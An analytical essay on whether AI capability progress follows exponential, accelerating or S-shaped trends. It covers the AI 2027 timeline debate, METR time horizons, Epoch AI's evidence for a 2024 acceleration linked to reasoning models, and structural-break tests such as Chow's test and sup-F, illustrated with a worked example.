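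The forecast had no written equation, so a pseudonymous physicist worked one out. As titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed, the doubling times form a geometric series, and the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, here 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α, which is 45 months. Setting α to 0.5 gives the simple hyperbola. The forecast depends heavily on α, since the limit comes after 30 months at 15% and after 90 months at 5%. The original forecast fixed α at 10% with no uncertainty, though a chart on its website mentioned 15%.

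The starting horizon doesn't appear in T₀/α. When a Reddit user lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. Each had three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. One became infinite before 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year. With some liberty about which points to ignore, titotal found six curves that arguably fit, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, but agreed with METR that so few points can't support anything more elaborate than an exponential.

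In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted that many lines fit the data and admitted a bug that had moved the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections moved the median of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, from August 2027 to November 2029. But AI Futures Project still defended the accelerating curve, and its argument on the nanosecond problem was stronger than titotal’s. It argued that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so a model with a tiny horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. If the 10% rule is applied backward, a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

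The same calculation gives a rough check against history. GPT-3, from May 2020, had an 80% horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15 minutes in February 2025, nearly five years later. That climb would take 5.7 years on the accelerating curve and 3.3 years with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. The accelerating curve is closer, but the result depends on the earliest points, which are as contested here as in economic history. AI Futures Project gives little weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR tested them on a different kind of task, and considers a two-second horizon for GPT-3 meaningless. titotal complained that AI Futures Project had left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a published chart, where they would have made the curve look worse. METR thinks it hardly matters for the trend whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. That's true of the slope but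 much less true of the curvature, because the difference is 2.6 doublings at one end of the series.

Data from after the forecast, however, are closer to a simple exponential than to the accelerating curve. For October 2026, twenty months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the accelerating curve gives an 80% horizon of about 12 hours, and the simple exponential, with its constant doubling time, gives 5.4 hours. The rough estimate from METR's November results is five to seven hours. This is weak evidence, because the new tasks are harder than the old ones and the two curves are only a little more than one doubling apart.

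The better arguments for acceleration are conceptual rather than drawn from the data, and AI Futures Project says it relies mainly on them. The first is that if an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, no task is long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth can't reach an infinite horizon at a finite amount of effective compute, so if such an AI can exist at some finite amount, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The second is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and better recovery from mistakes.

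To see how that could work, suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and any mistake it doesn't catch ruins the task.

| Share of mistakes caught | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 69 |
| 50% | 139 |
| 75% | 277 |
| 90% | 693 |
| 95% | 1,386 |

The horizon is inversely proportional to the share of mistakes that get through. If that share shrinks by the same number of percentage points every month, the horizon follows a hyperbola almost exactly, without any new discovery. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents already working like this on well-specified software, where they can write tests, find their own errors and keep trying. It describes 50% horizons as well into superexponential growth. It also finds that on many other tasks agents have poor judgment and trouble recognizing their mistakes. If the agent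 can never recognize 2% of its mistakes, the horizon in this example levels off at about 3,500 steps, and the hyperbola becomes an S-curve.

The argument from infinite horizons also doesn't give a date for the acceleration. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the limit, as the reply concedes. Lifland guessed that strong acceleration begins between horizons of weeks and months, which is beyond anything METR has measured. The curve is also meant to apply to effective compute, not time. If effective compute grows more slowly, a chart of horizons against dates could stay straight even though each doubling is getting easier.

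The shape of the curve depends on the measure. AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line with the log of effective compute while time horizons accelerate. If Lewis is right that no capability scale has equal steps, neither line is the true shape of progress, and a forecaster can straighten almost any curve by stretching the axis. The claim that "nothing broke" is then empty unless someone fixes the scale first.

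By August 2026 the forecasters were looking for another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the strong disagreement about the curve's shape a huge weakness, because it can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what they want to forecast, but extrapolating it still requires them to choose a curve.

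Any single number would also give a misleading picture of how their scenario has done so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found quantitative progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary analysis in July raised that to 75%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. A curve can be too high and still grow too slowly, and a hyperbola's future path depends mainly on its growth rate.

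### The plateau that was due in 2026

An S-curve also looks exponential early on, but it forecasts an eventual slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued for an S-curve, using METR's horizons for 15 frontier models up to November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

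Part of the disagreement comes from how they fitted it. METR fits the log of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the raw horizon. On that scale, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 16 times as much as missing a five-minute horizon by five minutes, although the second error is a factor of two. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. Their S-curve had less than a tenth of the exponential's squared error, but that is a contest on the S-curve's home ground, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. (Epoch AI has compared eight curves on its own index.)

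titotal had shown how treacherous such fits are. The AI 2027 forecast included an S-curve for RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, with a ceiling that the forecasters had guessed. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off almost at once. Lifland replied that this put the maximum score at 0.5 when the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1.0. On RE-Bench outside knowledge could rule out a bad ceiling. No one has a reference solution for the time horizon.

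Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau, and it's more interesting than the curve fit. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its data, size and ordinary training, and "reasoning" is the ability added by a reasoning model's extra training. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each matters. The reasoning term is zero for models without the extra training. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

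On this account, progress looked exponential because a new technology took over as the old one levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product's growth rate on a log scale is roughly the number of curves that haven't yet levelled off, so with two curves it falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Growth in such a product can only slow down, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. Growth in the full equation can speed up because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the proof doesn't cover the full equation.

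The single S-curve was wrong almost immediately. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's old figures, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August, so an inflection in June implies a ceiling between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

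The two-part curve was more cautious and takes longer to test. METR's old trend gave six to seven hours for February 2026 and therefore roughly 10 to 12 hours by July. From its inflection point onward, reasoning can at most double, so if base ability had already levelled off, the combined horizon should never go much above 20 to 25 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks, with no sign of a plateau. The gap between 25 and 27 hours is not meaningful by itself, but the harder tasks count against a plateau, and so does Opus 4.6 having reached 12 hours five months earlier than the curve predicted. Only four and a half months have passed since the two forecasts were due to diverge, barely more than one doubling at METR's pace, so a slowdown that began this autumn would still be hard to see.

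Ge and colleagues presented the plateau to show how fragile the exponential was, not as a firm forecast, and said that growth would continue if another breakthrough as large as reasoning came along. Their general hypothesis is hard to refute, because anyone can explain continued growth by adding a third S-curve, but it does change what a forecaster should look at. Under a plain exponential, the past growth rate is the best guide to next year's. If the trend is a stack of S-curves, next year's growth depends on how much improvement is left in the current technology and whether a replacement is ready, and fitting more curves to the horizons can't reveal either.

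### Why algorithmic progress may have no single rate

Forecasts based on effective compute need a figure for algorithmic efficiency, and most assume it grows by a constant multiple each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated the sources of those gains and concluded that there is no single rate of improvement.

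They started with a small Transformer, the modern type of model, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous estimates for changes they couldn't test, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

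Then they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one that takes more compute to reach. At 2017 compute levels, it was about 77-fold. They extended these results to 2023 compute levels, included a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. That is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, but much closer to it than the small experiments suggested. Gains that grow with scale make up 88% of the total on a log scale.

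Gundlach and colleagues show how the choice of baseline changes a measured growth rate. They consider a series of "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model, and each model in the series uses more compute than the last. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, which need about twice as much compute at every scale. The models are the same in both comparisons, and no one invents anything new between the first and the last.

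The 63% comes from growth in compute. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an advantage that rises with the 0.35 power of compute grows by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64-fold, a year. If compute only doubled each year, the apparent rate of algorithmic progress would drop to 27%, and if compute stopped growing, it would drop to zero. A forecaster who had fitted the trend against dates would mistake this compute slowdown for researchers running out of ideas.

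This matters a lot for any forecast in which compute growth slows. If compute stops growing for three years but efficiency keeps multiplying by 2.8 a year, effective compute still grows 23-fold. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 2.1-fold yearly efficiency gain. If only the 12% of that progress that doesn't depend on scale continues, efficiency improves by about 9% a year, and effective compute grows 1.3-fold over the same three years.

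*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual equation is misspecified. That equation is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, the paper offers

C = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 brings capability to 10,000. Under this equation, even a sudden leap in algorithms produced by AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

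But the same paper gives another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made those algorithms worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, they would look for something else, and efficiency might improve much faster than 9% a year. Lucas's critique therefore applies to the improved trend model too. Data from that period alone aren't enough to tell whether the bias toward large scale is a fact about algorithms or a result of when people searched for them.

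The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM's slope changes them a lot. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap with the Transformer. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. It gives strong evidence against one constant rate, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

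It also doesn't quite support the view that nothing broke. The switch to Transformers changed how fast loss falls as compute rises, which is a structural break. Only part of the benefit was available in 2017, though. The rest arrived over the following years as developers trained larger models, and on a chart against dates that part looks like steady progress with no clear start. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the next such change may look modest in small experiments, so researchers could have it for some time before anyone uses enough compute to notice.

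## The view that AI progress entered a new regime in 2024

The change in 2024 was much easier to see on a chart than the gradual gains from Transformers. Frontier capability has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September of that year. This is probably the best candidate for a real break in recent AI progress because the acceleration came with a known change in how developers train models, although by most estimates the acceleration began before that change.

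### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI extended its Capabilities Index back to December 2021 and kept the 17 models that had set a record. It then fitted a line with one bend to those records, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the evidence for a speed-up is much firmer than the estimate of its size. When Epoch AI resampled the records, the bent line fit better than a straight one 80–90% of the time, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. METR's time horizons gave a similar result, with a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

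An unusually slow stretch can make ordinary progress afterward look like an acceleration. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no model beat it on the index for almost a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists that run as a record. If GPT-4 was ahead of the trend, the slow year after it is weak evidence of the normal pace. But leaving GPT-4 out doesn't raise the early rate. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the index rose 11 points, or about 5 a year.

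The weakest part of the evidence for an acceleration is GPT-3.5's score, which has an interval from 104 to 122. If the true score were 104, the early rate would be about 11 points a year and most of the acceleration would disappear. Epoch AI itself advises caution with scores from before 2023.

This first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. A smoothly accelerating curve, like the one in AI 2027, might have fit the data better than either, in which case there would be no break to explain.

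### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made a broader comparison, fitting eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the log of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
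|---|---|
| One straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Reasoning models can start higher and improve at a different rate |
| Straight line with an optional bend | The rate may change once, on whatever date fits best |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
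| Power law | The rate rises in proportion to some power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again and repeated this until no results were left. The main criterion, which Epoch AI chose beforehand, was the error on results from the six months after each cutoff. If a curve predicts scores of 140 and 143 for two models that score 142 and 147, it misses by 2 and 4 points, so its root-mean-square error is √((4 + 16)/2), or about 3.2.

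Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that fills in daily values between records, and reached the same broad conclusions with each. Finally, it left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily series, and checked whether the ranking changed. Epoch AI also counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

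The two separate lines predicted best overall across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The two lines' better overall performance is some evidence against the view that the curve merely had the wrong shape, since the comparison also included an exponential and a hyperbola. But on any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

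The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. In June 2024, when the ECI test begins, there were no reasoning models, so a forecaster had no reason to draw a second line. By 2026, Epoch AI knew that the distinction between reasoning models and other models mattered. The result is therefore better evidence of what happened than of what anyone could have predicted.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. One is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The other is that the test was too weak to find a break, because the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared.

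If the first explanation is right, the break is real but narrow. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, easily checked work that suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. If the second explanation is right, WeirdML provides almost no evidence for or against a break. Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML would help show which explanation is right, provided their developers still make them available.

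In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two lines for the ECI. Scores rose by 6 points a year across ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year across thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The estimate also includes a jump in level. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

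### The same base model with more training

The evidence so far consists of curves fitted to scores, which alone can't show why the scores changed. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and then train the resulting base model further. If the later training explains reasoning models' scores, a developer should be able to get a large gain without a better base model.

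OpenAI seems to have made major gains without changing the base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model, and that major gains have come from more compute for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which uses internal measurements shared by the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores, however, were 127 and 149. At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

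GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pretraining. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI in February 2025. Two months earlier, o1 had scored 142.7 with an older and smaller base model.

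For practical purposes this is a structural break, because before 2024 developers used so little reinforcement-learning compute for this kind of reasoning that nobody could have estimated its effect from past data. A sceptic could still call it a missing variable, since a trend model that includes this compute might cover the whole period with one equation.

The phrase "reasoning models" covers several possible causes. Within a few months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, trained models to write out long chains of reasoning, and let them use far more compute on each answer. Epoch AI points out that these changes overlap but aren't the same. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 rules out better pretraining as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much each of the other changes contributed.

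### The acceleration seems to come too early

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. An independent two-segment fit to METR's time horizons puts the bend even earlier. Across thousands of refits, each leaving out a random fifth of the points, the median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and 95% of the breakpoints fell before mid-May.

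If those dates are right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration. At most they continued something that was already under way.

Some of the raw scores point the same way. On METR's first task pool, the best horizon stayed below nine minutes throughout 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024. Its October version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. METR's tasks in this range are almost equally difficult for AI, so a modest improvement could have produced the rise. But the best non-reasoning score on the ECI followed a similar pattern. It rose by 0.3 points in the year to February 2024 and by 11 points in the following year, so the line at 6 points a year averages two very different rates.

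One reply is that the important training methods were in use before the product was released. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering, which led some observers to suspect that Anthropic had already trained it by reinforcement learning on code that a computer could check. If so, the acceleration could have begun in spring 2024 and still have the cause that Epoch AI proposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't fit the timing, because OpenAI was using it in InstructGPT by January 2022. The suspicion about Claude is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without details of the training. The theory is also too flexible if its supporters can move the cause back to match whatever date the trend changes.

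A better reply is that Epoch AI's method could have dated the break too early. Its first analysis required the two segments to meet at the breakpoint, so the fitted line could bend but not jump. If the data jump, such a line has to start rising faster before the jump to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's later estimates do contain a jump. If we extend the line for reasoning models backward from September 2024, it crosses the line for non-reasoning models in early February, seven months before any reasoning model was public.

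This method would therefore give an estimate of roughly early or mid-2024 even if nothing had changed until September. Resampling can't correct the bias, because every resampled fit has the same restriction. The narrow range of dates in the fits to METR's data may be misleading for the same reason.

Another problem with the first dataset was that it listed Gemini 1.5 Pro only once, with a release date in May 2024 and a record score of 132.3. The September 2026 dataset separates the May version, which scored 127.2, from a September version, which scored 132.7. If we take Gemini's score out of May and let Claude 3.5 Sonnet hold the record instead, the best-fitting bend moves to about the middle of May. That is a shift of only five weeks, but it comes from changing one of 17 points. The two estimates from METR's data, April and October 2024, are also half a year apart. Breakpoints are hard to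 date even in much longer series than these.

The two-line curve, which splits the models by type, predicted better overall than the line with a free breakpoint. Splitting by type avoids choosing a breakpoint date, though it still depends partly on dates because Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The split also changes which companies are being compared, since OpenAI set four of the ten non-reasoning records and ten of the thirteen reasoning records.

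The dating problem looks much smaller when each company is followed separately. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that the acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Epoch AI's scores support this. OpenAI's best score rose only about 3 points in 17 months, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 129.1 in August 2024. Five weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6. OpenAI's scores do not bend in April, and they jump when the company is known to have changed its training method.

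Anthropic's scores show no comparable bend in 2024. They rose about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and about 13 points a year from then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Google was also catching up quickly. The frontier was flat during 2023 and early 2024 because OpenAI was ahead and improving slowly, and it began to rise in mid-2024 as competitors overtook GPT-4. The frontier series therefore combines two events, competitors overtaking GPT-4 and OpenAI's jump, into what looks like one early bend.

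This account still includes a break and mostly explains its date, but it makes the break less general. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If training models to reason were enough to double the rate of progress, Anthropic's scores should have started rising clearly faster that spring, but they didn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic scaled up this training later than OpenAI did, in which case the amount of reinforcement learning matters more than whether a company uses it.

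### Was the faster pace temporary?

The importance of scale suggests a different reading of 2024, in which the break was real but the new pace could not last, because reinforcement learning would soon use too much of the compute budget to keep growing faster than the budget itself.

The gains may also require very large increases in compute. On one reading of the charts for OpenAI's reasoning models, giving a model 100 times as much inference compute can raise its score on a hard test from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training. Such increases are practical only when the starting amount is tiny.

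On this reading, the apparent slope change is a level shift that takes a couple of years to complete. Suppose horizons double every three and a half months for two years, then go back to doubling every seven. After those two years, they will have doubled nearly seven times instead of about three and a half, making them about eleven times as long as the old trend predicted. Progress then runs parallel to the old trend, two years ahead of it. Extending the fast line for another two years would produce a forecast about eleven times too high.

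In autumn 2025, some supporters of this reading thought they could see the slowdown. In April, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about nine months. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose much longer horizon brought the doubling time since o3 down to about four and a half months.

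The main prediction was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and in one version the seven-month doubling time would return by the end of 2026. The ECI provides the clearest test so far. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress had dropped back to 6 points a year in December, the best score in June would have been about 158. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the bottom of its 90% interval is 159.3.

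No model had beaten it in Epoch AI's data by the start of September, but gaps that long between records are normal. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the upward trend "continues unabated".

METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months also counts against an early slowdown, but its longest horizons are less clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the January task pool. A year of seven-month doublings from there would lead to about 17 hours, and a year at the faster pace to about 57. The best figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported, 27 hours, is between the two. In March, Cotra had guessed that horizons on METR's earlier kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Because the November tasks are harder, the 27-hour figure can't show whether that guess or the forecast of a slowdown was right.

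The slowdown hadn't arrived by mid-2026, and perhaps still hadn't by November. But a slowdown in 2027 was always consistent with the argument, and a rough calculation suggests why it might take that long. Epoch AI puts o3's reinforcement learning at about 10% of its pretraining compute. If that ratio has quadrupled each year since April 2025, it reaches 100% around December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the ratio for xAI's Grok 4 was already between 10% and 100% in July 2025, so companies may reach the limit at quite different times.

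Progress from another source could also hide the end of the boost from reinforcement learning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. If that is right, the boost could fade while capability scores keep rising at the same rate or even faster. Developers could check for this by training the same base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and measuring whether each tenfold increase still improves capabilities as much as the last.

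## What structural-break tests can detect in a short series

Much of the dispute over 2024 is about how much better a bent line fits the data than a straight one, and whether chance could explain the difference. Economists have studied this problem since 1960, mostly using series with hundreds of observations, such as quarterly output. A series of frontier AI models may have only fifteen or twenty. The same tests work on a series that short, but they miss most changes that happened recently, and the textbook thresholds produce too many false positives.

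### Chow's test

The oldest of these tests comes from *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960), by the economist Gregory Chow. The forecaster picks a date, fits one straight line to the whole series, and then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more freedom. Chow's statistic measures whether they fit better by more than that extra freedom would explain:

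F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂) / k] / [SSR₂ / (n − 2k)]

SSR₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and SSR₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. There are n points, and each line has k parameters, here two (a level and a slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the remaining noise. If nothing changed at the chosen date, F should be near 1.

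Suppose a laboratory scores its latest model on a capability index every quarter for four years and gets these sixteen results: 124, 123, 127, 129, 128, 132, 132, 135, 136, 141, 140, 145, 146, 150, 150 and 154. A single line rises 8.2 points a year and leaves an SSR of 33.15. Splitting the series after the ninth score gives a line that rises 6.5 points a year and then one that rises 9.1, with a combined SSR of 18.83. So

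F = [(33.15 − 18.83) / 2] / [18.83 / 12] = 7.16 / 1.57 = 4.56

With sixteen points and no real change, F would exceed 3.89 only 5% of the time. It would reach at least 4.56 about 3% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the laboratory's progress sped up.

### The cost of searching for the date

That conclusion holds only if the forecaster had a reason to pick the ninth score before seeing the data. Usually the forecaster tries every date and keeps the one that gives the largest F. These are the results for the same series, leaving at least three scores on each side:

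| Break after score | SSR of the two lines | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 4.52 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 3.31 |
| 6 | 19.3 | 4.31 |
| 7 | 19.6 | 4.13 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 3.93 |
| 9 | 18.8 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 23.1 | 2.59 |
| 11 | 20.6 | 3.63 |
| 12 | 25.8 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 26.2 | 1.59 |

Testing eleven dates for a break makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large F. If there were no break and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 43% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

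Richard Quandt proposed using the largest value as the test statistic in 1960, and Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives its modern name, sup-F. For decades nobody had the right threshold for it. The ordinary theory breaks down because a break date has no meaning in a series without a break. Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated them from 100,000 simulations. For a change in both level and slope, the values (halved here to put them on the scale of F) are:

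| False-alarm rate | Date fixed beforehand | Search over the middle 70% of the series | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.31 | 5.00 | 5.54 |
| 5% | 2.99 | 5.86 | 6.40 |
| 1% | 4.62 | 7.78 | 8.29 |

Searching for the break date nearly doubles the 5% threshold. The laboratory's test statistic of 4.56, calculated from sixteen scores, is therefore significant only if the date was chosen in advance.

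Even 5.86 is too low for a series this short, because the table assumes a very long one. For the same reason, the table gives 2.99 for a fixed date, while sixteen points require 3.89. The problem can be serious even with far more data. In the lecture *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested about fifty years of quarterly US growth for a change in a seven-parameter equation. By Andrews's thresholds, a result that large would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. When Hansen simulated the test on series of the same length, the figure was 10.6%, and the break was no longer significant.

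Trend lines pose a further problem because Andrews's theory requires explanatory variables to be *stationary*, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In a trend model, the explanatory variable is the date, which only goes up.

A forecaster can use a *bootstrap* instead of the table. The computer draws at random from the residuals around the single line, adds the draws to the line to make an artificial series without a break, and runs the whole search on that series. After several thousand repetitions, the false-alarm rate is the share of artificial series with a sup-F at least as large as the real one. This method accounts for the search and the length of the series, but it still assumes that the residuals are interchangeable.

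A significant break may also be hard to date. In the laboratory's series, F is 4.52 for a break after the fourth score and 4.56 for one after the ninth, fifteen months later. Hansen gives a more striking example from the same US data, a well-known drop in the volatility of growth. One standard method dates the drop to within six months in 1983. Another, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gives a thirteen-year range, from late 1980 to late 1993.

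### Several breaks, and breaks at the very end

A series may have more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to any number of breaks in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). One of their methods finds the best single break, splits the series there and tests each part again, until no part has a significant break. This works in a long series even when there are several breaks, because the best single date will still fall near one of them. But in a series of sixteen points, two breaks would leave about five points to fit each line.

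An alternative is to compare the fitted curves directly and charge for complexity. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) does this with the formula

BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + p ln n

where p is the number of parameters and the lowest score wins. With sixteen points, each parameter costs ln 16, or 2.8. The single line scores 17.2 on the laboratory's series. Two lines score 13.7 if the forecaster counts only their four parameters, which looks like a clear win. But the forecaster also chose the date to suit the data. If the date counts as a fifth parameter, the score is 16.5, and if it counts as two parameters, because a free date adds so much flexibility, the score is 19.2 and the single line wins. A BIC comparison between a bent line and a straight one is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster reports how the date was counted.

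All these searches skip the ends of the series, where too few points remain to fit a line, but forecasters mostly want to know about the latest model. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, offers a test that works even with one new observation. It compares the misfit of the newest points with the misfit of every earlier stretch of the same length. Chow's test for this case is valid only when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

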